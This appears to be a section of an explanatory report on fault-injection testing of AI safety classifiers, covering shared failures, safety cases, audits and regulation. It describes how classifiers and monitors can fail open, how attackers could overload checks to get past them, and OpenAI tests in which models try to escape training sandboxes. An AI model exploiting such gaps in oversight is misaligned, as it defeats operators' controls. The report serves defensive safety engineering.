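Two checks give much less protection than simple multiplication suggests if they share causes of failure. Suppose each is down 0.1 percent of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down 0.001 × 0.001 = one millionth of the time. Now suppose that a tenth of each check's downtime comes from common-cause failures, single events that disable both. With u for the downtime of one check and β for the shared part of it, the calculation is:

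```
both down = β·u + ((1 − β)·u)²
          = 0.1 · 0.001 + (0.9 · 0.001)²
          = 0.0001 + 0.00000081
```

The result is about one ten-thousandth, a hundred times the figure for independent outages. If the example service fails open, the number of requests that miss both checks depends on β as follows:

| Shared part of the downtime (β) | Time with both checks down, per year | Requests that miss both checks, per day |
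|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 seconds | 10 |
| 1% | 6 minutes | 110 |
| 10% | 53 minutes | 1,008 |
| 50% | 4.4 hours | 5,003 |
| 100% | 8.8 hours | 10,000 |

Sharing reduces the number of requests that miss at least one check, from about 20,000 a day with independent outages to about 19,000 when β is 10 percent, because more of the outages overlap. An operator who tracks only this total could see a small improvement while the number of requests with no screening rises a hundredfold.

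The checks in the example service share a gateway and may also share a guard model, an account key or a peak in traffic, so it is a poor starting assumption that they fail independently. Popov and Strigini note that, according to both experiments and theory, even separately developed programs don't fail independently. A fault-injection test can show that an expired key disables both checks, but the operator needs outage records to estimate how often that happens.

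Those records are usually too short to support the one-in-a-million figure. Suppose the operator has recorded 20 independent outages, none of which affected both checks. By the formula for clean runs, the true share of such shared outages could still be as high as 14 percent. If shared and separate outages last equally long, β could be that high too. Common causes would add no more joint downtime than chance overlap does only if β were about 0.1 percent or less, and confirming that would take 2,995 outages without a shared one.

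## Use as evidence in safety cases and audits

The operator of the example service may have to convince a customer, a regulator or its own board that losing a check is not dangerous. A safety case gives a reason to think the tests the service passed were enough, which a list of those tests does not. The British Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts this definition. The format comes from safety-critical industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares AI developers' use of it with the practice there.

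### A safety-case fragment for the example service

Fault-injection results can support only one part of a full safety case. For the example service, that part might read:

```
Claim: averaged over a year, the loss of a safety check causes
       at most 2,000 unscreened answers a day.

Condition: each check fails to give a valid verdict on no more
           than 0.1 percent of requests.

Supports:
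  1. The fault list covers the ways a verdict can go missing.
  2. The gateway met every injected fault.
  3. The oracle told screened answers from unscreened ones.
  4. The tested build and settings match the deployed ones.
  5. Changes trigger new tests.
```

At 0.1 percent, about 20,000 of the 10 million daily requests lack a verdict from at least one check, so the claim allows the service to answer a tenth of them, or about 2,000. The 32 clean staging runs would put an upper limit of 8.9 percent on the failure probability, or about 1,790 requests a day, if they were a random sample of real faults. They aren't, so a serious safety case would add runs drawn from the operator's incident records. A claim of 200 requests a day would need at least 299 clean runs.

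Whether 2,000 unchecked answers a day is acceptable is a separate judgment. If the output check normally blocks one answer in 5,000, those 2,000 would include a harmful one every two or three days, and more often if harmful traffic rises during outages. The claim also depends on the share of missing verdicts staying within 0.1 percent. An attacker who overloads a check can push the share far above that, so the gateway has to count missing verdicts continuously, and the operator has to stop relying on the claim when the count passes the limit.

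For the first support, the operator can present the thirteen-entry fault list, the hazard analysis, and a year of missing verdicts from the gateway's records, with each missing verdict assigned to an entry on the list. A sceptic will reply that people list only the faults they can imagine, and that Google's engineers had not prepared for a policy with blank fields. The margin is also small. With tested faults at their limit of 8.9 percent, the claim fails if untested kinds of fault cause more than about 1.2 percent of the missing verdicts and the service answers all of those requests.

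More testing can't fully meet this objection, but the gateway's design can meet most of it. If the code releases text only after an explicit "allow", it blocks the answer even when the fault goes undetected. The operator would show reviewers the few lines that release text and demonstrate that no other route leads to the user. Some faults can still produce an "allow", such as a crashed classifier behind a working web server, and the operator has to keep sending probe items through the live service to find them.

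For each run, the number of requests that the gateway had to decide without a valid verdict is the evidence that the fault was activated. A run with a count of zero is void, as the four connection-reset runs in the invented campaign were at first. The test equipment itself may change the timing or route of the calls, creating a situation that never occurs in normal use. A run with the null fault, in which the injector changes nothing, addresses most of this concern.

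The oracle is harder to defend because much of its evidence comes from the component under test. In the invented campaign, the gateway's log listed streamed answers as refused although the user had received them in full. The operator therefore also needs a record from outside the gateway, which the test client provides by storing all the text it receives. The evidence should also include a campaign on a gateway altered to fail open, which the oracle must mark as a failure.

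For the fourth support, the operator can compare hashes of the tested and deployed builds, and compare exported settings from both environments. Hardware attestation could let an outsider confirm the build. But comparing settings covers only the systems that somebody thought to include, and in the invented campaign the old fallback address was in the app, outside the gateway's settings. The six production runs address this gap because they use the settings actually in place. They can't cover a hosted check whose supplier doesn't disclose its version, so the safety case should list that supplier's behaviour as an assumption, with the date of the last test consistent with it.

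To support the claim about retests, the operator can match the log of changes against the log of runs and show that each triggering change led to a new campaign. This check misses changes that were never logged, for instance when a supplier alters its error handling or an on-call engineer switches the gateway to fail open during an outage and forgets to switch it back. Scheduled tests limit how long such a change can go unnoticed, and the claimed rate determines how often they have to run. That rate allows 730,000 unscreened answers a year. A gateway that fails open on every missing verdict lets through 20,000 a day, so a week unnoticed uses up 19 percent of the year's allowance and a month 82 percent. If tests ran only every three months, one bad change could let through more than twice the year's allowance.

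Even if all five supports hold, they show only that the service applies the check, not that the check is accurate. Jin and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 recognised 54 percent of the unsafe texts in their test data. If the output check performed equally well and its 2,000 daily blocks were all correct, about 1,700 harmful answers a day would reach users with a valid "allow", compared with about two a day from failing open during ordinary outages. A full safety case therefore needs a separate branch on accuracy, which accounts for far more of the risk on an average day. The fragment matters most when an outage is long or when somebody can cause one at will.

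### Loss of a safeguard in published safety cases

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public example of a safety case for this kind of safeguard. In it, a hypothetical developer pays a red team to try to get past the safeguards and measures how long the team needs to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer uses a mathematical model to convert that time into an estimate of the risk from novices who attempt large-scale harm, then argues that the risk stays below a threshold.

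Evidence from fault injection would fit in two places. The first is the claim that the developer will maintain or improve the safeguards for as long as the assistant is deployed. Clymer and colleagues support this claim with the developer's own commitments and with the judgment that nobody outside the company seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. Neither point covers an outage, which can remove a classifier without anyone intending it.

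Another claim is that the evaluated safeguards are a conservative stand-in for the deployed ones, because the two differ only in the schedule for patching known jailbreaks, and that difference makes the evaluated safeguards weaker. A real deployment may also differ in load. If its classifiers respond too late at busy times and the service fails open, the red team has tested stronger safeguards than the ones in use at those times.

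Clymer and colleagues consider a sudden loss of safeguards, but the cause they model is a universal jailbreak, a method of getting an AI to answer any question as if it had no restrictions. They simulate novices who are partway through their attempts when the jailbreak appears. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, and the developer has committed to correcting the deployment within one month of identifying the problem.

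This simulation arguably covers an ordinary outage too. It assumes that the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards at all, whereas a model that has lost its classifiers still has its refusal training. The novices in the example also need at least two weeks of work, so one unscreened hour would help them little. The argument is weaker in three situations:

- If the service fails open silently, nobody identifies the problem and the month never starts.
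- If an attacker can overload the classifiers whenever it suits, the attacker has a lasting way around them, and the red team's results include it only if the red team was free to try the same thing.
- If a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, the developer can't react in time. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving threats as an open question.

An outage can also weaken safeguards that appear separate. In one example safety case, the output classifier blocks harmful answers and logs each incident. The developer bans users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, and adds jailbreaks the classifier identifies to the next day's training data. Without the classifier, harmful answers are no longer blocked, and the developer has less evidence for bans and loses one of its three sources of jailbreaks for training. The safety case evaluates bans in a separate exercise, which would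 not reveal this dependence unless someone also switched off the classifier.

The example follows a five-step plan from *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced AI models. As Clymer and colleagues apply the plan, the developer first states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, then describes them, evaluates them in the third and fourth steps, and assembles the argument in the fifth. AISI's definition of safeguards in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the post that introduced the plan, covers technical measures that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. It doesn't mention a safeguard that has stopped running. An operator can include that case in the first step by requiring the same protection whether or not every classifier is available.

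OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea at an earlier stage, calling for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines don't apply to deployed models. They recommend live monitoring that alerts an on-call person and automatically pauses the affected run but, as reported, have no rule for what happens if the monitor itself fails. A crashed monitor would raise no alert, so the run would continue unless something else stopped it.

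An OpenAI rule from the previous month comes closer to failing closed. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers monitor the model's activity and flag concerns to automated investigators. If an alert points to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule therefore favours stopping when staff are unsure, but as reported it doesn't provide for an automatic pause if nobody responds. It also applies only if an alert is raised. A tester could raise an artificial alert that staff can't clear, and see whether they pause the activity after 30 minutes. The tester could also switch off the classifiers and see whether anyone notices.

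By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. It states in general terms that if one layer of protection fails, OpenAI expects the others to prevent harm, limit it or alert staff. OpenAI also describes tests in which its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes used to contain its models during training. These tests show whether a layer withstands an attack. Testing whether the remaining layers are sufficient without it would require switching that layer off and repeating the attack.

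### Functional safety and where the comparison breaks

Makers of industrial and automotive electronics have used this kind of evidence for much longer. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Both give a defined role to fault injection, which IEC 61508 calls fault insertion testing. ISO 26262 lists it among the methods for verifying software and for testing the mechanisms that respond to hardware faults, and recommends it more strongly for functions that need a higher level of safety.

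IEC 61508 also defines diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that a system's automatic diagnostic tests detect while it is operating:

```
diagnostic coverage = rate of dangerous failures that the tests detect
                      / rate of all dangerous failures
```

The standard uses 60, 90 and 99 percent as its marks for low, medium and high coverage.

Suppose the output check of the example service fails 100 times a year, 90 times with a timeout or an error and 10 times with a constant "allow". If the gateway detects only the timeouts and errors, its diagnostic coverage is 90 percent. Sending a probe item every minute would also detect the other ten failures, each after at most about 7,000 requests. This is the nearest equivalent to a diagnostic test in a machine, which runs during normal operation as well as before delivery.

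Diagnostic coverage measures the share of faults a system detects, whereas coverage in fault-injection research also requires the correct response. A gateway that records every timeout but delivers the answer anyway has 100 percent diagnostic coverage for timeouts and zero coverage in the research sense. An operator who borrows the industrial term has to state which of the two they are reporting.

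The calculation in the standard also relies on failure rates, which manufacturers can estimate for a resistor or a memory chip from long records of similar parts. Nobody has such records for a guard model that its supplier updates every few weeks. Faults in error-handling code also don't occur at random, because the same condition produces the same wrong response each time. Both standards therefore treat design faults separately from random hardware failures and rely on controlled development methods to avoid them.

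A part also wears out without anyone choosing when, while an attacker can overload a check just before sending a harmful request. An industrial safety function usually acts on a measurable condition, such as pressure above a limit. A guard model has to judge what a text means, so it can give the wrong verdict even when it is working properly. The standards are a good guide to documenting faults, expected responses and evidence, but their percentages don't apply to AI safety services.

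### How an audit could work

A safety case is the operator's own argument, so a customer or regulator may want someone independent to test it. Before visiting the operator of the example service, an auditor would ask for:

- the failure policy for each check, and the expected results that the team wrote before its first run
- a record of every run, including aborted and inconclusive ones and those that failed before a repair
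- time limits, retry settings, preset breaker results and fallback addresses from staging and production
- suppliers' documentation of what happens when a hosted check fails
- a list of the year's outages, and of each occasion on which someone switched off a check or set it to fail open

These documents describe what the system should do, but the system may not do it. In Cisco's DefenseClaw, for example, the old `fail_mode` setting can read "closed" while the scripts that make the decision ignore it. A behavioural test can reveal such a mismatch, but it covers only one copy of the software on one day. If the operator runs gateways in 40 regions, the auditor can test a few of them and compare the build and settings of the rest with those, since neither method would be convincing alone.

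The auditor then watches the team repeat its runs. Watching all 32 combinations in the staging plan makes more sense than watching a sample, because they take less than three hours in total and a sample could miss failures. If two combinations still failed, an auditor who chose eight at random would have only a 44 percent chance of including at least one of them.

Random choice is more useful for faults outside the plan. The auditor might have the check reply one byte at a time, return its verdict in capital letters, or restart with a corrupt configuration file. The engineers who built the gateway shouldn't know which fault is coming, because they may prepare for it. Someone with authority over the service has to know, agree to the limits of the test and be able to stop it. In production, the auditor should protect the service as the operator does, by using tagged synthetic requests and a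 separate copy of the gateway.

The auditor needs the full traces of each run from the test client, the gateway and the check to match every delivered answer to its verdict and verify the operator's count. The traces can contain hashes instead of users' texts, which protects privacy and still allows the matching. If the operator won't release the data, the auditor can write the matching program and run it on site.

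Selective reporting is a risk even when nobody intends to deceive. If a timing bug gives each campaign an even chance of a clean result, a team that runs five campaigns and reports the best one has a 97 percent chance of reporting a clean result. Teams can also discard failures as "inconclusive". Sometimes that is correct, as with the connection-reset runs, but the team has to record the run and the reason for discarding it. To prevent quiet deletions, the injector can number its runs automatically and save them to write-once storage, which OpenAI recommends for the transcripts of AI agents, according to The Indian Express. The auditor then compares the number of runs in storage with the number in the report.

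A service can also become tuned to its tests. A developer who knows the plan includes a 503 error may write a special case for 503 and leave 502 to a handler that delivers the answer. More seriously, the gateway may treat requests with the test tag more strictly than ordinary ones. This can happen by accident, such as when test accounts belong to a customer group with stricter settings. The auditor can search the code for every place that reads the tag and compare the settings of test accounts with those of ordinary users.

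Real outages provide evidence that no one could have tuned to look good. The auditor can choose several past outages with different causes, find a few hundred requests in the gateway's records that got no verdict, and count how many the service answered. If the tests passed but the service answered these requests during real outages, the tests missed something.

### Duties to test, and duties a test can help to meet

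Few rules mention fault injection, but several create duties for which it could provide evidence. The closest to an explicit requirement is in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Since January 2025 it has required financial firms, except the smallest, to maintain a testing programme for their computer systems and to test those that support critical or important functions at least once a year. The act lists methods including scenario-based, performance, end-to-end and penetration tests. A separate article requires yearly tests of continuity plans, which must include switching from the main infrastructure to backups.

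A bank that used the example service for a critical function would therefore have a duty to test it. A suitable test would be to stop the output check and see whether a backup classifier takes over, provided the expected result is that the service keeps screening outputs as well as staying up.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its environment. Providers may achieve this with backup or fail-safe plans. Article 9 requires providers to test that a high-risk system meets the act's requirements, including those of Article 15, before it goes on the market and against metrics set in advance. Neither article prescribes what should happen when a safety check stops working. A fault-injection campaign with written expected results would be a natural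 way to meet both articles' requirements.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. An ordinary chat service will usually fall outside the high-risk category.

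Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers large frontier developers, defined as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including the safeguards it applies. From 2028, each must also hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the comparable laws in California and New York have no such audit requirement.

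Some of the details would suit the kind of audit described above. The developer may not make payment depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail and describe the audit's methods. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

But the section on audits doesn't require anyone to test what happens when a safeguard fails. It entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, but doesn't specify whether that includes running tests on the developer's systems. The developer may also restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to review materials on its premises. An auditor who wants to disconnect a classifier and observe the result should therefore secure that right in the contract.

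A test could also help a developer comply with the same section's ban on materially false or misleading statements about how it implements its framework. If the framework states that a classifier screens every answer, but the service fails open whenever the classifier is slow, the statement is false, although the act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer who had tested what happens when the classifier is unavailable would have a better basis for the statement, or would know to change it.

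The OWASP Top 10, a widely used but not legally binding list of the most serious security risks in web applications, has a new entry in its 2025 edition for the mishandling of exceptional conditions. Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* explains that the entry covers applications that don't prevent an unusual situation, don't notice it, or respond badly to it. It passes on the advice to fail closed and to run stress, performance and penetration tests.

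MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 weaknesses from MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws. One of them, CWE-636, is failing open. Others describe ways a lost verdict can become an approval, including catch-all exception handlers, unexpected status codes, and errors that a program detects but doesn't act on. MITRE warns against using the category to classify a vulnerability, so an auditor should cite the specific weakness. The list isn't binding by itself, but a customer can write it into a contract, which gives the supplier a reason to test its error handling even where no law requires such testing.
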